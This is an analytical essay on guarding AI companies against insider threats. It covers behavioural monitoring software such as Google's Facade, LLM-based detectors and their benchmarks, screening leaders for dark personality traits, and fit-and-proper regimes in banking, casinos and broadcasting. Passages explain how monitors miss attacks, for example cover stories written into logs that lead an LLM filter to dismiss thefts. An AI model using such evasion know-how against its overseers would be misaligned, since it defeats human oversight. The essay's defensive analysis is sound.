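The government's automated record checks missed Jack Teixeira because they didn't cover what he did at his computer. Behavioral analytics software could fill this gap. It learns how employees normally use an organization's systems and flags unusual activity for a person to review.

### How the software works

Google has used a system called Facade to monitor its own staff since 2018 (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024, *Facade*). It collects logs of which documents, database tables and internal web pages each person opens, but ignores their contents.

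It then scores how unusual it would be for a given person to open a given document. It describes a person mainly by their peers, such as the people they meet, exchange code reviews with or share a manager with, and a document by who has opened it before. A neural network turns each description into a list of numbers, and training brings the two lists close together when people like this one usually open documents like that one. The distance between the lists is the anomaly score. An advertising analyst would get a low score for opening a sales forecast and a high one for opening a chip design.

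Google had too few real betrayals to learn from, so the researchers created artificial examples by pairing people with actions that others had taken. When several people with similar colleagues do something odd at about the same time, they probably have a shared business reason, so Facade drops those events to reduce false alarms. It combines the remaining events into a weekly score for each person, and analysts review the people with the highest scores.

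Language models can also read what people write. In *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann, 2026), one model turns a period of someone's activity into a short list of risk indicators, and another judges how the indicators develop over time. An analyst can read this list much faster than raw logs. At the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, a language-model system cut manual review of security logs by about 90%, according to *RedChronos* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). That figure measures only the work saved, and the system could save as much work by overlooking real threats.

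### The CERT dataset

Most published accuracy figures come from the CERT dataset, which contains no real employees. Glasser and Lindauer's *Bridging the Gap* describes how Carnegie Mellon University and a company called ExactData generated it for a Pentagon research program. The data imitate 500 days of computer logs from a large organization. Each imaginary employee has friends, interests, a fixed personality and a changing level of job satisfaction, and rules connect these to behavior. For example, an employee whose co-workers lose their jobs becomes less satisfied and starts arriving late.

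Counterintelligence experts helped write a small number of betrayal scenarios. In one, an employee angry about layoffs uploads documents to Dropbox for personal gain. The generator then added entries to the logs to match the scenarios.

One popular release of the CERT dataset has 1,000 employees, 70 of them malicious, according to *Anomaly Detection for Scenario-based Insider Activities using CGAN Augmented Data* (2021). Only about 1.3% of the data relates to malicious activity, so a detector that never flagged anything would be nearly 99% accurate. The F1 score is more useful because it is close to 1 only if a detector finds most threats and most of its flags are right. *Chimera* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing detectors had an average F1 score of 0.99 on CERT, but 0.83 on a new dataset in which AI agents played the staff of 20-person organizations. The detectors did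 much worse when conditions changed after training.

A further drop is likely in a real workplace. Kantchelian and colleagues point out that CERT's innocent employees behave far more predictably than real ones, which makes false alarms look rarer than they would be. Malicious employees are also far too common in CERT, at 7% of staff. Some researchers make the data easier still. Alghamdi and colleagues tested their models on a sample in which 46% of the stretches of activity were malicious, and they acknowledge that their precision figures do not reflect the true rate.

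The most basic problem is that the dataset's makers decided what betrayal looks like. Glasser and Lindauer wrote that the data can be used to test whether a detector finds a given pattern, but not whether people who fit the pattern are more likely to be malicious. If a detector links lateness to betrayal, the link may only reflect a rule that somebody programmed. In *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*, Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues describe how Carnegie Mellon researchers later inserted fictional misuse into real users' logs. This makes the innocent activity realistic, but researchers still decide what the misuse looks like.

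### Results on real logs

Google's own test is probably the best available. Fifteen employees spent two weeks posing as malicious insiders and looking for sensitive material outside their normal work. One of their four targets was AI research, including model weights. With ten reviews a day, Facade would have found three or four of the fifteen, assuming analysts recognised every attacker they reviewed.

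That is impressive in a company with more than 100,000 employees, but most of the attackers would have gone undetected. Ten reviews a day for two weeks is 140 reviews, and only about 1 in 40 would have found an attacker, even with 15 to find. Malicious insiders are presumably rarer in practice, so a larger share of reviews would concern innocent people.

The test also suited Facade, because the organisers told the volunteers to look outside their usual area. Kantchelian and colleagues say Facade can't detect misuse that looks like a person's everyday work. At an AI company, that would include theft of model weights by an engineer whose job involves copying them.

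*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested language models as a filter between the software and the analysts, mostly in a simulation of a large technology company. A model removed 90% of the false alarms it received, but it also dismissed 31–44% of the attacks. It dismissed more when attackers wrote cover stories into the logs, which an insider could do by labelling a theft as a routine backup.

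Canale got better results by sending the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, bypassing the model. The full system then found 61% of attacks with about six false alarms a day, but only 17% of attacks of kinds it had not been tuned for. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Canale's systems found the simulated intruders only once within a limit of ten false alarms a day. Those records came from a single source and lacked much of the information the systems rely on, so the result may understate how well they work.

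Companies increasingly need to monitor the AI agents that work for their staff, but Facade doesn't yet cover these agents. In a live system described in *ADR* (2026), analysts judged 34% of alerts about agents' sessions to be real problems, 17% to be real but harmless, and 49% to be false. These alerts were correct far more often than reviews in Google's test, probably because the most common problem was exposed passwords and keys, which occurs much more often than betrayal.

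Value drift would be harder to catch than any of these attacks, because someone whose aims change but who keeps opening the same files produces no anomaly. Facade also updates its description of each person daily, and opening the same file repeatedly lowers the anomaly score, so an executive who gradually joined other teams' meetings and took over their projects might look normal at every step.

### What monitoring does to staff

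Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 70 samples in a meta-analysis, *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction*. They measured how strongly monitoring was correlated with four outcomes, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring |
|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 |
| Stress | 0.11 |
| Performance | −0.01 |
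| Harmful behavior, such as wasting company resources | 0.09 |

These effects are small, since a correlation of 0.1 accounts for about 1% of the differences between people. In a 2022 meta-analysis of 94 samples and 23,461 people, Daniel Ravid and colleagues also found no evidence that monitoring improved performance. Monitored workers were more stressed, whatever form the monitoring took, but they had better attitudes when employers monitored them openly and less invasively. In a 2025 review of the research, König also found little sign that monitoring improved performance, according to Scientific American.

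Most of this research is about monitoring for productivity, often in call centers, where workers know that a supervisor is counting their calls. Security software that runs in the background may bother people less, or more if they learn that it has been scanning their messages.

The link with harmful behavior matters most here, because security monitoring is supposed to prevent it. Chase Thiel and colleagues surveyed more than 100 American employees and found that monitored ones broke more rules. As downes.ca's *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* recounts, this included stealing equipment and deliberately working slowly. Employers may monitor more closely where staff already misbehave, but the researchers also found experimental evidence that monitoring can cause the problem. They gave about 200 people tasks on which they could cheat and told half that they were under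 surveillance, and the monitored half cheated more.

Thiel and colleagues think monitored people feel less responsible for their conduct. According to Advisory Board (2022), the effect was weaker when people felt fairly treated, which the researchers tested by varying how respectful the experimenter was. Cheating on a short task is very different from stealing model weights, and the prospect of detection might still deter a thief. But the results are a reason to doubt that more monitoring always makes staff more trustworthy.

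Andrew Moore and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon argued in *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (2016) that employers rely too much on watching and punishing staff. They recommended making staff feel supported, engaged in their work and connected to colleagues. Their evidence came from past incidents and a survey of organizations, so it can't show whether support prevents betrayal or whether well-run organizations have less betrayal for other reasons. Giving staff a fair hearing for their grievances is still worthwhile, and unlike monitoring, it doesn't produce false alarms.

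### What the law allows

The European Union's data protection law requires employers to have a lawful basis for collecting data about staff and to collect no more than they need. It also generally bars them from letting software alone make a decision as serious as dismissal. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer workers' emotions from their faces, voices or typing rhythm, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban does not cover written text, so an employer could scan chat messages for anger without breaching it, though data protection law might prevent this.

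The AI Act also treats AI that monitors workers' behavior as high-risk, which brings duties such as human oversight. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in late 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

Since 2023, California's privacy law has given employees of larger companies the right to see data about themselves. Regulations in force since January 2026 require a company to do a risk assessment when it systematically observes staff and uses software to infer traits such as reliability. From 2027, companies must also give notice when software makes decisions such as dismissal without real human involvement. A company could largely avoid the notice rule by having an analyst with the authority to reject alerts review each one. Neither California nor the EU forbids a company from running a system like Facade.

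### Who oversees the monitors

Monitoring gives power to whoever runs it. A manager could use a record of who meets whom to find a spy, but also to find out who has been talking to a critic of the company. Google reduces this danger by leaving out private meetings and personal accounts. Another company could include them without its staff ever knowing.

The software can also treat dissent as a risk, even if nobody intends it to. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) tested ten language models on simulated messages, tickets and logs that included three insiders. The disgruntled insider's passive-aggressive chat messages count as a warning sign, while the malicious insider deliberately keeps a neutral tone. Software that looked for a negative tone would therefore find the disgruntled insider more easily than the malicious one.

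*Scalable and Ethical Insider Threat Detection through Data Synthesis and Analysis* (2025) describes using language models to score employer reviews on job sites for signs of insider threat. The models' scores differed widely from people's on only 5 of 385 reviews. This shows that models and people interpret reviews similarly, but not that people who criticise their employer are dangerous.

An employee who suspects that a model is unsafe may read other teams' test results and contact people they don't usually meet. Software like Facade could have difficulty distinguishing this from what Google's volunteers did. *HBEE* (2026) warns that unusual behavior can also have other innocent explanations, such as illness, family trouble, a new role or neurodivergence. Its simulation also suggests that ranking people by how much their colleagues suspect them could disproportionately flag innocent people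 if the real insider adapts.

Defenders of monitoring can reply that safeguards would prevent most abuse. An independent custodian could hold the logs and require a written reason before anyone looked up a named employee. The system could record every search, and outside auditors could check the results.

A custodian would probably stop casual snooping, but not a chief executive who could replace the custodian. The board or an outside body should therefore appoint the custodian. The custodian would also need watching, because someone with a whole company's logs could check whether anyone suspected them, as Robert Hanssen did with his FBI access.

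Recording searches helps only if somebody reads the record. A manager might also get names without searching, by adding "contact with journalists" to the warning signs or lowering the threshold for one team. The custodian should have to approve these changes too.

Auditors could look for bias by comparing the people under review with the staff as a whole. Suppose 50 of a company's 1,000 employees have formally raised safety concerns, and analysts review 200 employees in a year. If raising concerns made no difference, about 10 of those 200 would have raised them. If the number were 30, the company should have to explain why. The reason might be innocent, since people with concerns may open more unusual files. Google checks whether some categories of staff are overrepresented among its detections, but it does so internally.

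Explaining an individual alert is harder. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) audited language models trained on CERT data. When the score included personal details such as job and personality, a model ranked an insider's bad days above the same person's normal days about 68% of the time. Leaving those details out raised this to 85%, so the original score had partly reflected who the person was. The patterns inside the model that seemed to explain an alert also changed with the group of workers used for comparison. Angdembay recommends that auditors set part of their method in advance and disclose the comparison group, since a company could otherwise choose whichever explanation suited it.

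An AI company could avoid many of these problems by monitoring the model weights more closely than the staff. It could raise an alert whenever someone copied the weights without an approved task, which would not require reading anyone's messages or guessing their mood. This would catch some thefts that Facade would miss, because even an engineer who copied weights every day would need approval for each copy. The same rule could apply to the chief executive, with alerts going directly to the board.

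## Character: screening candidates for psychopathy, narcissism and related traits

Monitoring only works on people who already have access. Some researchers who worry about the long-term effects of AI want to check candidates' character first and keep callous, manipulative or cruel people away from powerful AI. Psychologists can measure such traits, but they developed most of their methods for prisoners, patients and anonymous volunteers rather than for people competing to run an AI company.

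### The dark traits and how psychologists measure them

Psychologists call psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism and sadism "dark" traits. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, define them roughly as follows:

- Psychopathy combines boldness and impulsiveness with a lack of empathy and guilt, and often with antisocial behavior.
- Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance, with an excessive need for admiration.
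- Machiavellianism is a tendency to manipulate and deceive people for power or wealth, with little concern for morality.
- Sadism is taking pleasure in other people's suffering.

The best-known measure of psychopathy is the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised, developed by the psychologist Robert Hare. An examiner interviews the person, reads their file and gives a score of 0, 1 or 2 on each of 20 items, such as pathological lying and lack of remorse. Male offenders average about 22 out of 40, and researchers commonly treat 30 as the threshold for psychopathy, according to *Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010).

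Questionnaires are cheaper. People rate how much they agree with statements such as "Hurting people would make me very uncomfortable." Colleagues can also rate a person, often in a "360-degree" review, which collects ratings from superiors, peers and subordinates.

All of these scales measure traits that vary by degree, so any cut-off is partly arbitrary. *What is malevolence?*, an essay that develops Althaus and Baumann's argument, describes a survey of 43,093 American adults. About 6.2% had narcissistic personality disorder if only one symptom had to cause problems in their life, but 1.0% did if every symptom had to cause distress or impairment.

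A company that relied on the total score from Hare's checklist could also pass the people Althaus and Baumann worry about most, those who are cruel, grandiose and manipulative but can control their impulses. Eight of the 20 items cover emotional coldness and how a person deals with others. Someone with the maximum score on all eight and zero on the rest would total 16, which is below the average offender's score and far below the usual threshold of 30.

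### The case for screening

Althaus and Baumann cite Hitler, Stalin and Mao, who all seem to have had strong dark traits. They argue that people with these traits are especially keen to gain power and may be good at getting it, and that advanced technology would increase the harm such a person could do. In an AI project, someone like this might ignore warning signs or threaten rivals, and a dictator with sufficiently advanced AI might never lose power. Althaus and Baumann compare screening to a security clearance, which would be too intrusive for a routine job but is acceptable when the stakes are high enough.

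Screening might be worthwhile even if dark traits are no more common among controllers than among the public. *What is malevolence?* puts the prevalence of psychopathy at 2% or more. If it is 2%, a randomly chosen group of 50 controllers would have about a 64% chance of including at least one psychopath.

In *Reasons for optimism about measuring malevolence to tackle x- and s-risks*, Harris (2024) proposes testing politicians, civil servants and staff at AI companies for malevolent traits. Employers could test people before hiring or promoting them, or during regular reviews. They could reject everyone above some score or weigh the score alongside other information. Harris thinks noisy screening is probably better than none. That seems right if a high score leads to a closer look, but much less so if it leads to automatic rejection, because most people flagged for a rare trait are harmless.

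The historical argument for screening has weaknesses. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that historians may look harder for dark traits in leaders who did great harm and overlook them in leaders who did good. Instability and extremist ideology also helped cause the worst atrocities. A later essay, *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, warns about fanatics, who may sincerely endorse terrible values. A fanatic who was kind to colleagues could easily pass a test for dark traits. The essay suggests that information security and preventing AI-enabled coups may do more good than many other measures, and neither requires anyone to judge a candidate's personality.

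### What studies of managers found

Paul Babiak, a consultant, and his colleagues studied 203 managers and professionals whom seven American companies had picked for management training. Babiak scored each of them for psychopathy, and eight (3.9%) scored 30 or more. That share is higher than in the general public, but much lower than the one in five chief executives whom newspapers have reported to be psychopaths. The average score was 3.6, and four-fifths of the group scored 3 or less.

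To compare this group with the public, the researchers converted the scores to a shorter version of the checklist. On that scale, 5.9% of the managers scored high enough to suggest possible psychopathy, compared with 1.2% of a community sample, even though the average manager scored slightly lower than the average member of the public.

Eight people are too few for a precise estimate. Even if the companies had chosen the 203 at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 8%. Babiak was also the only person who scored them. But the study is still useful because it compared the scores with the companies' own ratings:

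| Company's rating | Correlation with psychopathy score |
|---|---|
| Communication skills | 0.33 |
| Strategic thinking | 0.30 |
| Creativity | 0.27 |
| Leadership skills | 0.04 |
| Performance appraisal | −0.41 |
| Management style | −0.49 |
| Being a team player | −0.71 |

High scorers impressed people but were hard to work with and did their jobs worse. Some of the correlations may be too high, because Babiak had interviewed colleagues before scoring each person, and their opinions could have influenced both the score and the job ratings. Still, several people with very high scores held senior jobs, and their companies saw them as future leaders despite the poor ratings.

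Landay, Harms and Crede (2019), in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?*, combined 92 samples and found that people with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective once they did. They concluded that concern about psychopathic leaders "may be overblown". In a summary for other psychologists, Landay and Harms suggested that moderate psychopathic tendencies might help a leader, because boldness makes hard decisions easier. Grijalva, Harms and colleagues (2014), in *Narcissism and Leadership*, found that narcissists also become leaders more often than others but are no more effective.

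These are averages over thousands of mostly ordinary people, so a weak average link doesn't rule out a few extremely dangerous leaders. The ratings may also be unfair to women. Iowa State University (2018) reported that colleagues marked down women leaders with psychopathic traits but not men with the same traits. A company that relied on such ratings might reject a woman for conduct it would excuse in a man.

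*The Enemy Within One's Own Ranks* (Roth and Klehe, 2025) combined 166 samples covering 49,350 people and found that psychopathy substantially lowers performance and increases harmful behavior at work. An earlier review, O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues' *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior*, had found only weak effects. The effects in the newer study were mostly larger for secondary psychopathy than for primary psychopathy. *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance* (Hedrih, 2026) describes people with secondary psychopathy as impulsive and hostile, and those with primary psychopathy as cold and calculating. Ordinary misconduct is therefore a better sign of secondary psychopathy, which worries Althaus and Baumann less, than of primary psychopathy.

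### Integrity tests

Employers have used integrity tests for decades. Some of these questionnaires directly cover theft and attitudes to it, and others cover personality traits that might go with dishonesty. A large 1993 review by Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt estimated a correlation of 0.41 between test scores and supervisors' ratings of job performance. *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*, a report version of the review, adds that the tests predicted disruptive behavior in general better than they predicted theft alone.

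Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (2012), found much less encouraging results across 104 studies. Test scores correlated with misconduct at 0.42 when employees reported their own misconduct, but at only 0.15 when researchers used employers' records and 0.11 when they used reports by other people. Someone willing to admit to dishonest attitudes on the test may also be willing to admit to misconduct, which would raise the first figure without making the test any better at finding people who lie. But employers' records miss a lot of misconduct, so 0.15 is probably too low.

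The two correlations would lead to very different screening results. Suppose a company wants to screen out the worst future offenders, meaning the top 5% for misconduct, and that misconduct and test scores both follow a bell curve. Rejecting 10% of applicants at random would remove 10% of these offenders. Rejecting the 10% with the worst test scores would remove about 16% of them if the test's correlation with misconduct is 0.15, and about 33% if it is 0.42.

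Van Iddekinge and colleagues also found that studies by test publishers reported a correlation with job performance of 0.27, compared with 0.12 in studies by others. Ones and colleagues objected that the new review covered only part of the evidence, and that something other than bias could explain the publishers' better results. The publishers said in *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"* that the review had confirmed that their tests were meaningfully related to misconduct. Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012) replied in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* that only about 30% of the studies they could obtain from the 1993 review met their criteria.

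The reviewers disagreed mostly about which studies to count, and an AI company can't settle that. It could reasonably use an integrity test as an inexpensive way to screen candidates for junior jobs. But the research mainly concerns ordinary problems such as theft and absenteeism, and it provides little evidence on whether the tests can identify someone who would use an AI system to take over a company.

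### Faking

A clever candidate can tell which answers an employer wants. *What is malevolence?* calls questionnaires "pretty useless" for finding the most malevolent people in high-stakes hiring, because those who fake their answers are probably more worrying than those who don't.

Althaus and Baumann want researchers to develop tests that nobody can fake, perhaps by measuring brain activity. In a comment on Harris's proposal, Clare Harris lists other possible tests, such as measuring how much a person's pupils widen at disturbing pictures. She acknowledges that many of the effects are small and that no method would be useful alone.

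William McAuliffe, who studied this problem for a doctorate, replied to Harris that measures that are harder to fake are also much noisier. Easily faked measures therefore tend to predict individual behavior better, despite their bias. Combining several noisy tests would help if their errors were unrelated, but nobody has shown that this works for dark traits. Researchers would also have to develop the tests on diagnosed psychopaths, who may differ from people clever enough to avoid a diagnosis.

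Some police forces test officers more directly, by staging situations in which an officer could behave dishonestly, apparently without being seen. An AI company could similarly give an engineer a chance to copy a harmless file without the required approval. Such a test measures conduct rather than personality, but staff would resent it if managers used it often, and a patient thief might wait for a better opportunity.

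### Biased examiners

Candidates find it harder to fake answers in an interview with a trained examiner than on a form, but examiners can be biased. Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues tested this in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files, and misled them into believing they were working for either the prosecution or the defense. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores.

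The same problem occurs in real trials of sex offenders, where opposing experts' scores on Hare's checklist had an agreement of only 0.39 (1 would be perfect), according to Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training*. The differences consistently favored the side that had hired the expert. Experts don't seem to notice this bias in themselves. Murrie told Pacific Standard, for *Bias in the Court*, that the participants typically thought it affected people unlike them.

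A company's examiner would face similar pressure. A board that has already chosen its next chief executive will want a low score, while a board looking for an excuse to dismiss someone may want a high one. Using two examiners who work separately and don't know what the board wants would reduce the bias. An outside body should choose and pay them, because examiners hired by the company may learn which results get them hired again.

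### Disability law and stigma

In the United States, some personality tests count as medical examinations. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), a federal appeals court ruled on a company that required employees to take a set of tests for promotion to management. The tests included most of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, which clinicians use to help diagnose mental illness. The company argued that it had only measured personality traits, but the court held that the inventory was a medical examination because its designers meant it partly to reveal mental illness and the company's use of it could harm the job prospects of people with a mental disorder.

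The Americans with Disabilities Act bars employers from requiring medical examinations before they make a job offer. After a conditional offer, an employer may require one if everyone entering the same kind of job takes it. For existing staff, an examination must be job-related and necessary for the business. Ordinary honesty tests usually don't count as medical examinations, but Hare's psychopathy checklist probably would, so an AI company would have to give it to applicants only after a conditional offer and be ready to defend any rejection.

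Even a lawful test could harm people. Althaus and Baumann warn that governments might falsely label their opponents psychopaths, and that it may be unfair to judge people by traits they can't change instead of by what they have done. A leaked score could also hurt someone's job prospects for the rest of their career.

*What is malevolence?* argues that people can treat someone with compassion and still keep them out of power. An observer might think there is a 30% chance that someone has strong dark traits without condemning them. Individuals may manage this, but a personnel department probably won't if the person's file is labelled "psychopath". A company could keep the label out of its files by having outside examiners hold the scores and send the board only questions about specific conduct.

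### Founders

Many AI companies are run by their founders, who never applied for the job. Harris points out that it is easier to reject a candidate than to dismiss someone, and a founder with a majority of the votes may be impossible to dismiss. A board could ask such a founder to take a test, but could do little if the founder refused or failed.

Investors have more influence while a founder still needs their money. By the time the company is valuable enough for everyone to worry about its founder, the founder may no longer need anyone's permission. Investors could insist on an independent check before each large investment, and on a right to remove the founder from control of the models if the check uncovered serious misconduct. But they may not insist on these terms if they fear losing the deal to a rival.

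### Asking former subordinates

A simpler way to judge someone's character is to ask people who have worked for them. Karen Landay, the lead researcher on the leadership review, recommends 360-degree feedback over promoting people based on quarterly reports, according to Iowa State University. In Babiak's study, colleagues gave high scorers poor ratings even though managers usually chose their own raters, and the companies didn't act on this evidence.

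Colleagues' ratings can also be unreliable. Clare Harris expects that candidates could charm or threaten their colleagues into giving them good reviews. Landay and her co-researchers note that victims of abusive bosses often find another job instead of complaining, so the people with the most to report may have left before anyone asks for ratings.

An AI company could deal with much of this by having an outsider choose interviewees from payroll records, including former employees. The outsider would ask everyone the same questions about actual events, such as whether the candidate had ever punished someone for bringing bad news. The company would have to release former staff from any agreement not to criticize it. One angry former employee's account shouldn't disqualify a candidate, but a board should worry if three people who don't know each other describe similar retaliation.

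The board should also examine how the candidate has used power before, including whether they followed rules they could easily have evaded and what they did when somebody overruled them. Court records, old board minutes and settled complaints could help show this. The method works for founders as well as applicants, doesn't require a diagnosis and is much harder to fake than a questionnaire. It is less useful for someone who has never managed anyone, and a patient schemer could behave well for years.

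Interviewing former staff also has a better chance than a personality test of detecting value drift. Althaus and Baumann describe dark traits as relatively stable over a lifetime, so someone who passed a personality test at 30 would probably pass again at 45, even if power had changed what they were willing to do. People who left the company in different years can each describe the leader they knew, and an interviewer who compared their accounts might notice a change that current staff had got used to.

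## Fitness to lead: tests for bank directors, casino owners and broadcasters

In some industries, a regulator can refuse or dismiss a founder even when the company's board can't. Under a fit-and-proper test, the regulator judges whether someone is honest, competent and sound enough to run or own a licensed business. Banks, casinos and broadcasters face some version of this test, and anyone designing one for AI companies could learn from their regulators' mistakes.

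### Bank directors

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area and assesses the people who join their boards. Its *Guide to fit and proper assessments* (2021) uses five criteria:

- Experience. A chief executive normally needs ten years' recent experience in finance, much of it in senior jobs. Anyone with less gets a closer look.
- Reputation, which includes criminal cases and regulatory investigations, even unfinished ones.
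- Conflicts of interest, whether they come from personal, professional, financial or political ties.
- Time. A director of a significant bank may generally hold one executive post and two non-executive ones, or four non-executive ones.
- Collective suitability, meaning whether the board as a whole has the knowledge it needs.

The ECB can approve a candidate, refuse one, or attach conditions such as training or giving up another job. It can also reassess directors when new facts emerge, and can remove them. Anyone who wants to own 10% or more of a bank also needs approval. A revised EU directive, due to apply from January 2026, extends supervisors' checks at large banks to finance chiefs and the heads of risk, compliance and audit.

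Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime began for banks in March 2016. Regulators must approve a chief executive or chair before that person takes the job, and may do so only if satisfied that he or she is fit and proper. Each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities, and the bank must reassess their fitness every year. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed a lighter version, with fewer jobs needing approval in advance.

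Formal refusals are rare in both systems, largely because banks tend to withdraw a candidate once supervisors express doubts. The number of refusals therefore understates how many candidates the test keeps out. It also doesn't measure how many unsuitable people supervisors approved.

In 2010 the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's bank regulator, let Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister, chair the Co-operative Bank. He had worked in a bank for about four years, some four decades earlier. Officials interviewed him and were reassured that two deputy chairs knew more about banking. In 2013 the bank turned out to need £1.5 billion in new capital. That November Flowers told a parliamentary committee that the bank had assets of about £3 billion, when the true figure was around £47 billion. MPs later heard that he had done very well in the psychometric tests the bank used to choose its chair.

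The chair's lack of experience was plain from his CV, so the regulator could have avoided this mistake without a subtle test of character. It had let the other directors' strengths make up for his weakness. Assessing a board's suitability as a group is sensible, but it's a poor reason to approve a chair who can't follow the accounts.

Regulators also approved Jes Staley, who became chief executive of Barclays in 2015. In 2019 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) asked the bank about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Staley approved a reply that misstated how close they had been and when they were last in contact. The FCA later decided to ban him from senior jobs in finance, and in 2025 a tribunal upheld the ban. The 2015 approval had not uncovered the friendship, but the FCA could still demand an answer four years later and punish a misleading one. No one has that power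 over the head of an unregulated company.

### Casino owners

Nevada law is stricter in that applicants for a gaming license must prove that they are qualified, which includes having good character, honest associates and money from a suitable source. They also pay for the investigation. Anyone who acquires more than 10% of the voting shares in a public casino company must normally apply too, although investment funds can get a waiver.

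The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is incomplete. If investigators can't establish where an applicant's money came from, Nevada can refuse the license for that reason alone, whereas a regulator that had to prove the money came from crime would have to grant it. The rule suits an industry in which organized crime used to hide behind respectable owners.

Even strict rules depend on what the regulator finds out. Crown Resorts had run Melbourne's casino since 1994, and Victoria's regulator had to review its suitability every five years. Crown passed its 2018 review. The next year, journalists reported that it had dealt with gambling promoters linked to organized crime. In February 2021, an inquiry led by Patricia Bergin, a former judge, found the company unsuitable to run its new casino in Sydney, partly because money launderers had been able to use its subsidiaries' bank accounts.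 That October, a royal commission in Victoria also found Crown unsuitable and called its conduct "illegal, dishonest, unethical and exploitative". A royal commission in Western Australia followed.

Its rival Star passed a regular review in 2016, but in 2022 the barrister Adam Bell found it unsuitable to run its Sydney casino. Among other things, Star had disguised about A$900 million in gambling money from Chinese bank cards as hotel expenses. Bell investigated again in 2024 and found Star still unsuitable.

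The inquiries considered much the same question as the earlier reviews but reached a different answer. They could compel people to hand over emails and testify in public, and they didn't simply accept what the company told them. A periodic review that relies on what the company chooses to disclose can repeatedly approve the company despite the same misconduct.

Crown also shows why a test should cover owners as well as directors. James Packer, its largest shareholder, left the board in 2018 but continued to receive confidential information and influence the company.

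Neither Crown nor Star lost its casino. The Victorian commissioner thought that closing Crown at once would hurt thousands of workers and the state's economy, so the government appointed a special manager with power over the business and gave Crown two years. Parliament also reversed the usual presumption, so that the license would end unless the regulator was clearly satisfied that Crown had reformed. The investment firm Blackstone bought the company in 2022, and in March 2024 the regulator let it keep the license. Star's Sydney casino also stayed open under an outside manager.

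### Broadcasters

British law requires Ofcom, the communications regulator, to be satisfied that a broadcaster is fit and proper for as long as it holds a license. In 2012 Ofcom reviewed whether Sky still met that test, after journalists at a newspaper owned by News Corporation, which held 39% of Sky, had hacked into people's voicemail. James Murdoch had chaired Sky and had also run the newspaper business. Ofcom found no reasonable basis for concluding that he had deliberately done wrong, and Sky kept its license, but Ofcom held that his conduct had "repeatedly" fallen short of what it expected of a chief executive and chairman.

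Ofcom's limited options help explain that result. It licensed the company, not the people who ran it, so a finding against Sky would have threatened channels that more than ten million households paid for, because of a director who had already stepped down as chair. Ofcom does revoke licenses for lack of fitness, as it did with the Russian state channel RT in March 2022, but few people in Britain depended on RT.

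In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) also considers character. Under its 1986 policy, it looks mainly at misconduct that suggests a broadcaster will lie to the commission or break its rules, and it generally counts other wrongdoing only after a court or agency has ruled on it. Waiting for a ruling protects applicants from rumor, but it's slow. An applicant whose case goes to a hearing must prove that it is qualified, but the FCC has the burden of proof when it wants to revoke an existing license.

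| | Who must prove fitness or unfitness | Are large owners covered? | Can the regulator remove one person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British banks | The bank at appointment, the regulator for a later ban | Yes | Yes |
| Nevada casinos | The applicant | Yes | Yes |
| British broadcasters | Ofcom must remain satisfied | As part of judging the company | No |
| US broadcasters | The applicant at first, the FCC for revocation | As part of judging the company | Not directly |

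The last column probably matters most for AI. A regulator will hardly ever close a company that the public depends on, so its threats are more believable if it can remove the chief executive while the company carries on.

### The accord of September 2026

No country appears to apply a fit-and-proper test to people because they lead an AI company. The EU's AI Act and California's 2025 law on frontier AI regulate companies and their models, but neither requires anyone to approve a chief executive. The closest American equivalent is the requirement that senior managers of companies doing classified work hold security clearances. But a company can give that work to a subsidiary and formally exclude the parent's executives from it, so the person who runs the whole company may not need a clearance.

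On September 29, 2026 President Trump and executives from six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of controls:

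1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unauthorized access to other systems.
2. An internal team that checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that problems get fixed.

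The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord leaves open whether these measures will later become law, but creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump called it morally binding and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

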